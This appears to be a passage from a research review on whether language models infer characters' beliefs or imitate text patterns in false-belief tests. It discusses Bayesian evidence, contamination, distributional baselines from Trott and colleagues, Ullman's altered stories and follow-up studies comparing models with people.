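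A behavioural marker loses its value as evidence when a system has learned from records of that behaviour, even if the system does not intend to deceive. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. It does not arise for octopuses and crabs, because they have not learned to copy human behaviour.

The argument extends to tests of reasoning, and a little arithmetic shows how. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that a system infers beliefs as follows:

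odds after = odds before × P(pass | it infers) / P(pass | it does not infer).

Suppose the odds that a system infers beliefs are 1 to 1 before a test, and that systems that infer them pass 90% of the time. (All figures here are invented.) If systems that don't infer them pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But if training on similar stories lets those systems pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%, and so provides almost no evidence.

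Tests of reasoning are easier to protect from gaming than tests of sentience. Andrews and Birch doubt that any verbal test of sentience could prevent gaming, and they want researchers to look for deep features of a system's architecture instead. Someone testing reasoning can also create a problem whose answer nobody has written down. This makes a system less likely to pass without inference, provided the problem's structure is new and not just its names and objects.

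A narrower problem is contamination, where test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Hu and colleagues describe a variety they call "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items that testers used to expose its failures. They compare this to a multiplication program that adds every problem it gets wrong to its table, so its score keeps rising although it has learned nothing about multiplying. They recommend testing open models, which stay fixed after release.

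Even an unpublished test item can be too easy. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. One could check for this by swapping the two rooms.

### When failure is misleading

A model can pass a test without the ability being tested, but it can also have the ability and fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, draw on the same distinction between competence and performance as Hu and Levy, and define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. They complain that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount language models'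 successes, while treating failures as evidence that the models lack competence.

A model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, because the task also requires something else, called a side demand. Andrew Lampinen noticed that in a study of nested sentences, the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Altered false-belief stories can have the same problem. If a story depends on a bag being transparent, a model that can reason about beliefs may still get it wrong because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing.

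A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A model may also have learned a general method for an arithmetic problem and still make errors because memorised answers interfere with it.

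This defence is easy to abuse, since almost any failure can be blamed on a side demand. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the side demands of each test and add control conditions for them. In the bag example, researchers could ask the model whether a person looking at the bag can see what is inside. If the model says yes and still gets the person's belief wrong, a failure to understand transparency is unlikely to explain the error. Hu and colleagues also want people to take the same tests, because people make mistakes too.

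Giving a model extra help also does not settle whether it is inferring or imitating. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that if a model improves after a reminder or a worked example, the ordinary test understated what it could achieve. The model may still have lacked some of the knowledge it needed, because the help may have supplied it. A model that keeps failing despite the help may still have the ability.

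Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They call this mechanistic chauvinism. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if no person uses that method, but a model that relies on a huge table of memorised sums cannot, because the table is no help with a new sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the habit of dismissing abilities in animals because they do not look human.

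Whether a model reasons is a separate question from whether it reasons as people do, and evidence on one can leave the other open. One could argue that people are the right standard because human thought is the only sure example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point for the search but not as a requirement. This qualifies Hu and colleagues' view that tests should focus on computation match. A model might track what each character has seen by a method that no person uses. It would fail a test of computation match, but it would still be inferring what John believes.

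### What a theory-of-mind test should measure

All these errors are problems of what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The construct is the ability itself, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of validity, which go back to work by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. If a false-belief test ranked models in exactly the same order as a test of general reading comprehension, there would be little reason to think it measured theory of mind in particular.

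A test that is valid for people may not be valid for language models. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, consider a test in which a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and has to say what a friend would expect to find there. The child must keep her own belief apart from her friend's, and we know from experience what that is like. It is much less clear what the same test measures in a model. Such tests also mix language with thought. People who have lost much of their language to brain damage can still show that they think in other ways, such as by composing music, but a text-only model can show it only through language.

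Quesque and Rossetti found problems even with the human tests. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), they argue that most of the classic ones do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, set out the two criteria that Quesque and Rossetti propose:

- **Non-merging:** the task must require people to keep their own mental state apart from the other person's. If you and I both think the remote control is on the sofa, my correct answer about your belief may only report my own.
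- **Mentalizing:** a simpler process must not be enough to produce the right answer. Someone who sees a person laugh and says that she is happy may only be recognising a facial expression.

According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tasks meet both criteria, while tests that involve naming emotions from photographs of eyes do not. That judgment is about people, and there is some disagreement about whether the tasks meet the first criterion, non-merging, when they are given to models. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) warns that a model usually reads the whole conversation, which gives it "omniscient knowledge" and can blur the line between its own perspective and a character's. Kim and colleagues rely on the same fact to keep the two apart, because a model that has read everything has information that an absent character lacks. They seem to be right about John's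 story, in which the text gives the book's new location but John doesn't know it. In the control version, John watches the move, so his belief matches the text. That version fails the non-merging criterion by itself and is useful only in comparison with the original.

The second criterion is harder to meet with text. A story may give the answer away with a sentence like "Carlos did not see this, so he does not know", or the right answer may share more words with the story than the wrong one. Kim and colleagues write wrong answers that share many words with the text, so that a model that relies on matching words will choose them.

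### What each explanation predicts

A test can tell inference from imitation only if the two would produce different results. Researchers must also say beforehand what imitation would look like, because otherwise a sceptic can attribute any success to some subtler pattern in the training text. The test items should be new in structure, with controls for simple cues and for demands unrelated to the inference being tested. Millière and Buckner recommend also examining the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour, as the Othello experiments did.

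The main kinds of test separate the two explanations as follows:

- **Statistical baselines:** inference predicts that a model will still respond to what John saw after researchers account for simpler patterns of wording, while imitation predicts that those patterns will explain the response.
- **Altered items:** inference predicts that answers will change only when an alteration affects what the character should believe, while imitation predicts that they will follow the story's resemblance to familiar ones.
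- **Coherence between answers:** inference predicts that answers to different questions about John will fit a single account of what he believes, while imitation predicts that they will vary with the wording and sometimes conflict.
- **False premises:** inference predicts that a model will work out what follows from a premise it has reason to think false, while imitation predicts that it will drift back to what people usually write.
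- **Fits of rival cognitive models:** inference predicts that a formula which includes what would have happened otherwise will fit a model's judgments best, while imitation predicts that a formula based on surface cues will fit at least as well.
- **Action:** inference predicts that a model will use what it has worked out about John's belief when it chooses what to do, while imitation predicts that it may describe the belief correctly and then act as if John knew everything.

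## How much of human belief attribution do word statistics explain?

People who expect John to look in the box may be working out what he knows, or they may have learned how such stories continue from years of hearing and reading English. Psychologists were interested in the second possibility before anyone tested it on language models. They disagree about how much of our ability to attribute beliefs is innate and how much children develop through experience, including exposure to verbs like "know" and sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies".

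Unlike a child, a base model learns only from text, so whatever part of the human pattern its probabilities can predict must be learnable from text, at least in principle. This part is the distributional baseline. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, had already used models in a similar way to study the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that depends on how expected a word is. Predictions from GPT-3 and two other models matched the N400 more closely than people's judgments of how predictable the words were.

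### From log odds to a baseline

For false-belief stories, the method has three steps:

1. Measure the model's log odds for the object's original location against its new one, in every version of every story.
2. Fit a formula that predicts which location each human reader chose, using the model's log odds and incidental features such as which location the story mentions first.
3. Add one more predictor, whether the character saw the move, and test whether the formula now fits the human answers better.

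For John's story, the full formula is roughly

ln[P(reader says box) / P(reader says basket)] = *a* + *b* × (model's log odds) + *c* × (incidental features) + *k* × (John saw the move).

If the model's log odds fully account for the effect of John's knowledge on human answers, *k* should be about zero. The usual test compares how probable the actual answers are under the formula with and without the last term. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log likelihoods. If knowledge had no effect beyond the log odds, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

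Because *b* can take any value, a model can pass this test even if its effect is weaker than people's. If seeing the move lowers people's log odds by 3 in every story and the model's by only 0.7, a *b* of about 4.3 makes the two effects equal, and *k* is still zero. A model fails when its log odds vary for reasons that don't affect people, or when they barely change in stories where people's answers do. Accuracy is therefore worth checking as well.

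### GPT-3 and 613 people

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, applied this method to GPT-3. They wrote 12 new scenarios. In one of them, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, and Anna later moves the book to the basket. Each scenario has 16 versions, which come from four two-way choices:

- Sean watches the move, or he is away.
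- The last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
- The story mentions the box first, or the basket.
- The story mentions the box most recently, or the basket.

The story includes the sweater so that every version mentions each location twice. A model therefore cannot succeed by counting words or repeating the latest location. Sean leaves the room in both conditions, but when he watches the move, he leaves afterwards, so a model that has learned only that people who leave rooms end up mistaken will get that version wrong.

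Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom read one passage and typed the missing word. They kept 613, mainly by excluding people who could not say where the object started and ended up. Those participants were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for GPT-3. GPT-3's log odds depended on whether the character had seen the object being moved, but adding the character's knowledge to a formula based on those log odds improved its predictions of human answers (test statistic 30.4). Trott and colleagues concluded that text can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs but does not fully account for human sensitivity to them.

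The gap in accuracy depends heavily on who counts as an attentive reader. If the researchers had ignored the questions about the start and end locations, and dropped only answers that named neither location, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. They justify excluding people who got those questions wrong by noting that three quarters of the wrong answers named neither location, which suggests that people were not reading. That seems reasonable, but they did not apply the same filter to GPT-3, whose score includes the 14% of items on which it got at least one of those questions wrong.

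OpenAI had also trained the GPT-3 model further to follow instructions, so it was not a pure text predictor. When models could produce any word, this version was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the largest base version. The base figure is probably the better estimate of what GPT-3 had learned from text alone.

### Forty-one open models

A single model is weak evidence about what can be learned from text, and OpenAI has since withdrawn this one. Trott and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 41 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, using the same 192 passages and 613 people. After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion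 parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3.

No model fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on human responses. The test statistic for adding the character's knowledge ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 across models. These figures are not comparable with GPT-3's 30.4, because the earlier analysis allowed the effect of knowledge to differ between scenarios, which makes the test stricter. An instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B predicted human responses best, accounting for 26% of the variation in human log odds across passages.

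Model size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points, while instruction tuning and the amount of training text made no significant difference. But Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that size helps only with enough training text. They tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models at successive points in training. The Pythia models, trained on at most about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite its much larger training set.

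### The effect of "thinks"

The wording of the last sentence also affected which location people and models chose. Both chose the original location more often after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the", whether or not Sean had seen the move. For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of that choice by about 2.8. Trott and colleagues found that the size of this effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the 41 models' effects, while the effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any model.

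Linguists explain the effect of "thinks" as an anti-presupposition, a hint that the reported belief may be false. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store". A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would normally say that Alex "knows" it, so a speaker who says "thinks" hints that Bo may not have gone.

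A model could learn this from text fairly easily, because the habit is tied to one common verb. The model still has to know which location would make the belief false, but in these stories that only requires tracking where the book is now. To track Sean's knowledge, the model has to combine more information: who was in the room, when the book moved and who is looking for it. No single word indicates what Sean knows, and the same words lead to a different answer if the events happen in a different order. Trott and colleagues suggest that this requires a situation model, a representation of the people, objects and events in the story, which may be harder to learn from text.

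The 49th percentile figure depends on which models were sampled. The effect of "thinks" grows with model size, so a sample with more large models would have put people lower in the range. But many models show an effect at least as strong as the human one, and this supports the argument.

Rivière and colleagues found a case in which the verb overrides the facts. They changed the last sentence to be about the character who had moved the object and so must know where it is. In Sean's story, this would be "Anna thinks the book is in the". OLMo 2 13B still gave the original location a higher probability after "thinks". It leaned further towards that location when the other character had been away, as if Sean's ignorance had carried over to Anna. The model was good at reporting where objects were and who had moved them, but not at naming who had first put the object down, so its representation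 of the story lacks information needed to infer beliefs.

### Seventeen models and two kinds of error

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192 passages to 17 more recent open models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They reported the two knowledge conditions separately, which matters because a model that always named the original location would get every false-belief passage right. Overall, each extra billion parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, but larger models did better only when the character was away during the move, and did worse when the character had watched it. Adults also find the passages where the character watched slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller.

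The table converts the accuracy figures from their OLMo 2 case study, measured at the end of the main training phase, into the percentage of passages in which each base model preferred the original location. A perfect model would score 100 when the character was away and 0 when the character watched.

| OLMo 2 model | "Goes to get", away | "Goes to get", watched | "Thinks", away | "Thinks", watched |
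|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model scores 94% on false beliefs, but it gives the same answer 81% of the time when the character knows the truth. After "goes to get", it scores only 54% on false beliefs, but its answers depend much more on what the character saw. With "goes to get", the difference between the false-belief and true-belief conditions grows steadily with model size, from 2 points to 58. Across both wordings, the largest model's difference averages 46 points. Human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points.

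Larger models therefore show both a stronger habit with "thinks" and more sensitivity to the character's knowledge, and a score for false beliefs alone mixes the two. The researchers also changed the habit directly in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. For each scenario, they averaged the difference in internal activity between matching "thinks" and "goes to get" passages in the other eleven scenarios. Adding this difference to a "goes to get" passage made the model more accurate when the character was away and less accurate when the character had watched, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

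Memorised test items are unlikely to explain the OLMo results. The developers publish the training data, so it can be checked. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found links to the test's online archive in the web crawl behind the data, but the crawler had not captured the passages, and no passage appeared word for word in the later training data. The training data presumably still includes many stories of the same type.

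Instruction tuning improved overall accuracy and partly corrected the models' tendency to name the true location after "goes to get" when the character was away. Reasoning training also raised overall accuracy, but it made that error worse and lowered accuracy when the character had watched. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that reasoning training specialises models in false beliefs that the text signals with "thinks". However, they measured the probabilities before the models could write out any reasoning, so the result does not show that models do worse after reasoning about the story. They also tested reasoning models from only two families.

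### Would a larger model close the gap?

Scores don't rise regularly enough with model size to show that the gap is a limit of small models rather than of text. On the trend line, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 8 points, which would be enough to close the gap between the best models and people. But Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and these scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but none fully accounted for the human effect. Size alone may not close the gap if the habit with "thinks" also keeps growing.

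One model's log odds are also an imperfect estimate of the patterns in text, and a related predictor can pick up some of what they miss. The character's knowledge might therefore improve the formula even if people relied entirely on those patterns, because no model had captured them well enough. So a failure to explain away the human effect is weaker evidence against a purely text-based account than the very large test statistics suggest.

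None of the baseline studies tests a 2026 frontier model. Trott and colleagues accept that such models would plausibly do better, but consider them poor measures of what can be learned from text alone because developers disclose little about the models' training or tools.

Newer tests suggest that simple belief questions are no longer hard for strong models. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked models to complete "Carol thinks the cup is" after a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, usually by favouring the last colour mentioned, while three with 7 billion succeeded with the colours in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both well behind the current frontier, made no errors. These items are much easier than Sean's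 story, though, because the text states whom Carol saw. A model could pass by finding the colour that goes with the name after "sees".

Models still do poorly on harder questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four frontier models on beliefs about beliefs. A first-order question asks what John thinks, a second-order question asks what Mary thinks John thinks, and so on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 92.0% of first-order questions correctly but only 32.5% of fourth-order questions, while the average across the four models fell from 73.5% to 20.0%. People also did poorly at the high orders, answering about 9% of fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly in a small pilot in which they could not reread the stories. The 92.0% cannot be compared with the 82.7% that people scored on Trott and colleagues' passages, because the models gave written answers to different stories. Neither of these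 newer tests includes a distributional baseline.

### What a closed gap would mean

If a base model predicted human answers so well that the character's knowledge added nothing to the prediction, that would show that text contains enough information to produce the human pattern. It would weaken the case that innate knowledge or social experience is necessary, but it would not show that people learn the pattern from text. GPT-3 had seen more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. Children also hear words while watching the people who say them, which may teach them more per word.

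It would also not show that the model was doing something simpler than inference. "Word statistics" covers anything that a learner can extract from text, and one way to predict stories about mistaken people is to track what each character has seen. The distributional baseline does not distinguish a model that does this from one that has only learned how stories usually end. Contrary to the hope behind the method, inference and imitation could give the same result, because the character's knowledge would have nothing left to explain whether the model inferred beliefs exactly as people do or was a perfect imitator.

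Trott and colleagues described how readers could draw opposite conclusions from GPT-3's success. Someone who judges by behaviour would credit GPT-3 with a weaker form of the human ability, as many researchers do with infants and apes that pass similar tests. Someone who holds that no system without a body or a social life can attribute beliefs would conclude that the test is flawed. Trott and colleagues did not choose between these views but thought experiments on the underlying processes could help.

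Steele and colleagues have since done experiments of that kind on 7-billion-parameter models from three families. They gave the models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and located a small part of the internal activity that determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the fact. They then copied this activity from a run in which the model was asked about reality in another story into a run in which it was asked about Anna's belief. The answer changed from blue to red, the real colour in Anna's story, rather than the colour from the other story. These models therefore have a mechanism that separates what a character believes from what is true, although they learned it by predicting text.

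## Do models still track beliefs when the story is altered?

The mechanism that Steele and colleagues found keeps a stated belief separate from the facts. Most stories don't state the belief, so a model has to infer it from what the character saw, read or heard. To test whether models do this, researchers have changed a familiar false-belief story so that the character is no longer mistaken. The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024 and cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer systems have long surpassed both models, so these results are out of date, but the arguments about them still apply.

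### Kosinski's forty tasks

The dispute began in February 2023 with the first version of Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). GPT-3.5 answered 93% of its false-belief questions correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). But Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that every story had a character with a false belief. A model that always answered that the character was mistaken would therefore have scored 100%.

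Kosinski then made the test much stricter. For the version published as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character is right, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly, two for each story. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, matching the performance of six-year-old children, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

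Much of GPT-3.5's fall from 93% to 20% could come from the scoring. A model that gets each prompt right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right, and so solve the task, 31% of the time (0.93<sup>16</sup>). By the same rough calculation, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% of single prompts, and random guessing would solve one task in 65,536. GPT-4 therefore cannot have relied on always naming the label or the original location. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that the controls exclude such simple rules, but they want researchers to test other explanations too, such as associative learning, as people who study animal minds have learned to do.

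### One story and its altered twin

Ullman (2023) answered the first version of Kosinski's paper within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which used two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after "She believes that the bag is full of". It also identified the real contents, giving "popcorn" a probability of 100% after a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks.

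Ullman then made the bag out of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". A model that infers beliefs should reason that Sam sees popcorn and therefore believes the bag holds popcorn. A model with a shortcut, such as "when a label contradicts the contents, the character believes the label", should still answer "chocolate". The original story cannot separate the two because both lead to "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 95% in the altered story, and it did much the same in three other versions:

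| What changes in the story | Answer from the shortcut | Answer from inference | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | chocolate | chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | no reason to say chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | popcorn | 87% |

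Ullman also used a less direct prompt, "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". In the original story, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%, a log odds of 1.8 for chocolate. With the transparent bag, it gave them 36% and 58%, a log odds of −0.5. So the model got this prompt right, although it had just failed the prompt about what Sam believed. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, then traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space was enough to make GPT-3.5 prefer "chocolate", which suggests that it doesn't reliably track what Sam can see.

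In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "basket" a 98% probability for where John thinks the cat is. It still chose the place where John had left the cat when the containers were see-through (94%), when the cat sat on them instead of in them and John looked around the room (97%), and when Mark had phoned John to say he would move the cat (97%). It also gave "basket" 99% for where Mark thinks the cat is, although Mark had put it in the box himself. Rivière and colleagues later found a similar error in OLMo 2.

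Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it is 99% of the way to multiplying. The comparison works only if the altered story is no harder for someone who can track beliefs, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is harder.

### From two stories to forty

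Two stories are a small sample, so Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's 40 stories. GPT-4 was right on 97.5% of the original stories about moved objects. Its accuracy fell to 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move, 68.8% when the question concerned the person who had moved the object, and 0% both when the containers were transparent and when "in" became "on". Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six sets of social reasoning problems, and none did well on all six.

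Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so GPT-4 must have chosen the false-belief answer every time to score zero. Davinci-002, an older model from the same company, had scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". Newer models did better on the original stories but worse on these altered ones, as one would expect if they had learned the usual ending more firmly. The larger models tested by Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed a similar trade-off between false and true beliefs. However, the percentages are coarse because the moved-object part of the test had only 73 questions across all its versions.

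Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as that someone who looks into a clear box knows what is in it. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as relevant, so that a label influences the answer even when Sam cannot read it.

GPT-4's scores do not fit the idea that it ignores what characters know. It usually changed its answer when the character had been told about the move, but never when the character could see the object through a transparent box. The story states what the character was told, but GPT-4 has to infer how a transparent box affects the character's beliefs.

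### Is it belief, or knowledge of transparent bags?

GPT-4's score of zero may reflect trouble with something else the task requires, rather than a failure to reason about beliefs. Shapira and colleagues concede that understanding the transparent container takes some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably lack too. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the step the model was missing by adding it to the text. They took 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers, changed a few words at a time and ran each version 20 times. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating.

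| Wording added or changed | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| "transparent" only | 20% |
| "see-through" in place of "transparent" | 20% |
| "that anyone can see inside of" | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ... and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| ... and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| ... and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against Keller and Eisenmann's suggestion that models struggle here because they have never seen a transparent bag. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when the text said that she recognised the contents. The version in which she recognises the label is almost identical in length and wording, so the gain did not come from adding a sentence or moving the label further from the question. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% when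 the text said that she recognised the contents.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed because it did not infer that a person who looks at something recognises it. That would mean GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the added words changed its answer in the right way. But if GPT-4 is told that Anna recognises the ice cream, it already has what she knows and only has to connect this with her delight. Inferring what people believe from what they can see is a large part of what a false-belief task is supposed to measure, and GPT-4 did not do this without help.

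The wording of an altered story can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that children usually watch a false-belief story acted out with dolls, and can ignore irrelevant details. In a written story, the writer has chosen to mention each detail. If the text adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may wonder why and decide that the label must be her only source of information. One of Shapira and colleagues' items introduces a label with "Yet, confusingly", which may also draw attention to the wrong answer. People pick up on such hints in conversation, as a model may do here.

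### People on the same items

Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. GPT models did poorly too, as in the earlier studies, and Hu and colleagues note that they still did significantly worse than the people. But the human failures undermine the rule that one failure outweighs many successes, because by that rule people would lack theory of mind too.

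Ullman partly answers this, much like the point about children and the mirror test. We already have reasons to think that other people work roughly as we do, so a person who misses the transparent bag has probably been careless. We have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, so we learn more from the same mistake. This seems reasonable, but it means that the conclusion depends partly on prior beliefs about machines, not just on the altered stories.

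In the main part of their study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with about 50 people on each of five tests. All three models were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones written for the study with the same logic but different content. Memorised wording therefore cannot explain their success, though a memorised plot could. GPT-4 also matched or beat people on every other test except one about faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it.

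In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include this information. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 got every item right on this version, so it had made the inference but been too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2 outscored people on the original question, but further variations suggested that it was simply inclined to say that characters didn't know things. These results are a good reason to vary tests both to find abilities the original question missed and to check whether high scores come from a response bias.

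*ToMBench* (2024), a larger collection of newly written problems, reports similar results. GPT-4 trailed people by about 11 points on average (75.3% against 86.1%) but outscored them on the false-belief task. Keller and Eisenmann miss this exception in their overview, which puts GPT-4 about 10 points behind on all of the tasks. Models of that period had learned false-belief stories better than any other part of theory of mind, and these stories also have the most recognisable plot.

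### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

A similar weakness appeared in moral judgments. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios were very close to people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), by Schröder and colleagues, changed a few words in each of 30 such scenarios to alter its meaning. For example, someone who found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner now tried to locate its key. The final sample of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People's average rating of the briefcase scenario fell from 3.36 to −0.47 with the new wording, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 3.64 to 3.74.

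The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and people's (1 is a perfect linear match) and how much the rewording changed the ratings on average.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
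| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. That training gave it no clear advantage here.

People's ratings of the new versions correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the originals. A model that ignored the rewording and repeated the human ratings of the originals would therefore score 0.54, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.53. Llama and Centaur scored slightly higher, and their ratings changed about half as much as people's. The drop in agreement with people was statistically significant for all four models. It is less certain that Llama and Centaur treated the two wordings as more alike than people did, because that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, a separate analysis found that the rewording affected their ratings differently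 from people's.

Some of the new scenarios are odd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone offers to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error, though a model might still have rated what the writer probably meant. But many of the changes were not strange. When a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Schröder and colleagues infer that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than of meaning. That describes GPT-4o mini's ratings well, but four models are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and none was near the frontier even in 2025.

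### Do the early failures persist?

The tests of Ullman's alterations described above include no model newer than GPT-4. Even Keller and Eisenmann, writing in July 2026, illustrate the dispute with results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those results cannot show whether a 2026 frontier model would still say that Sam believes the label.

The evidence from newer models is indirect. The strongest ones did well on Steele and colleagues' colour stories and on the simple questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, but neither test takes a familiar plot and changes it so that the character is no longer mistaken. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories in which the character watches the move are closer to such a test, but the models in that study could not write anything out before answering. A reasoning model can first write that the bag is transparent and that Sam will recognise the popcorn, which is roughly the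 sentence Pi and colleagues had to supply. This would probably help, but it still needs to be tested.

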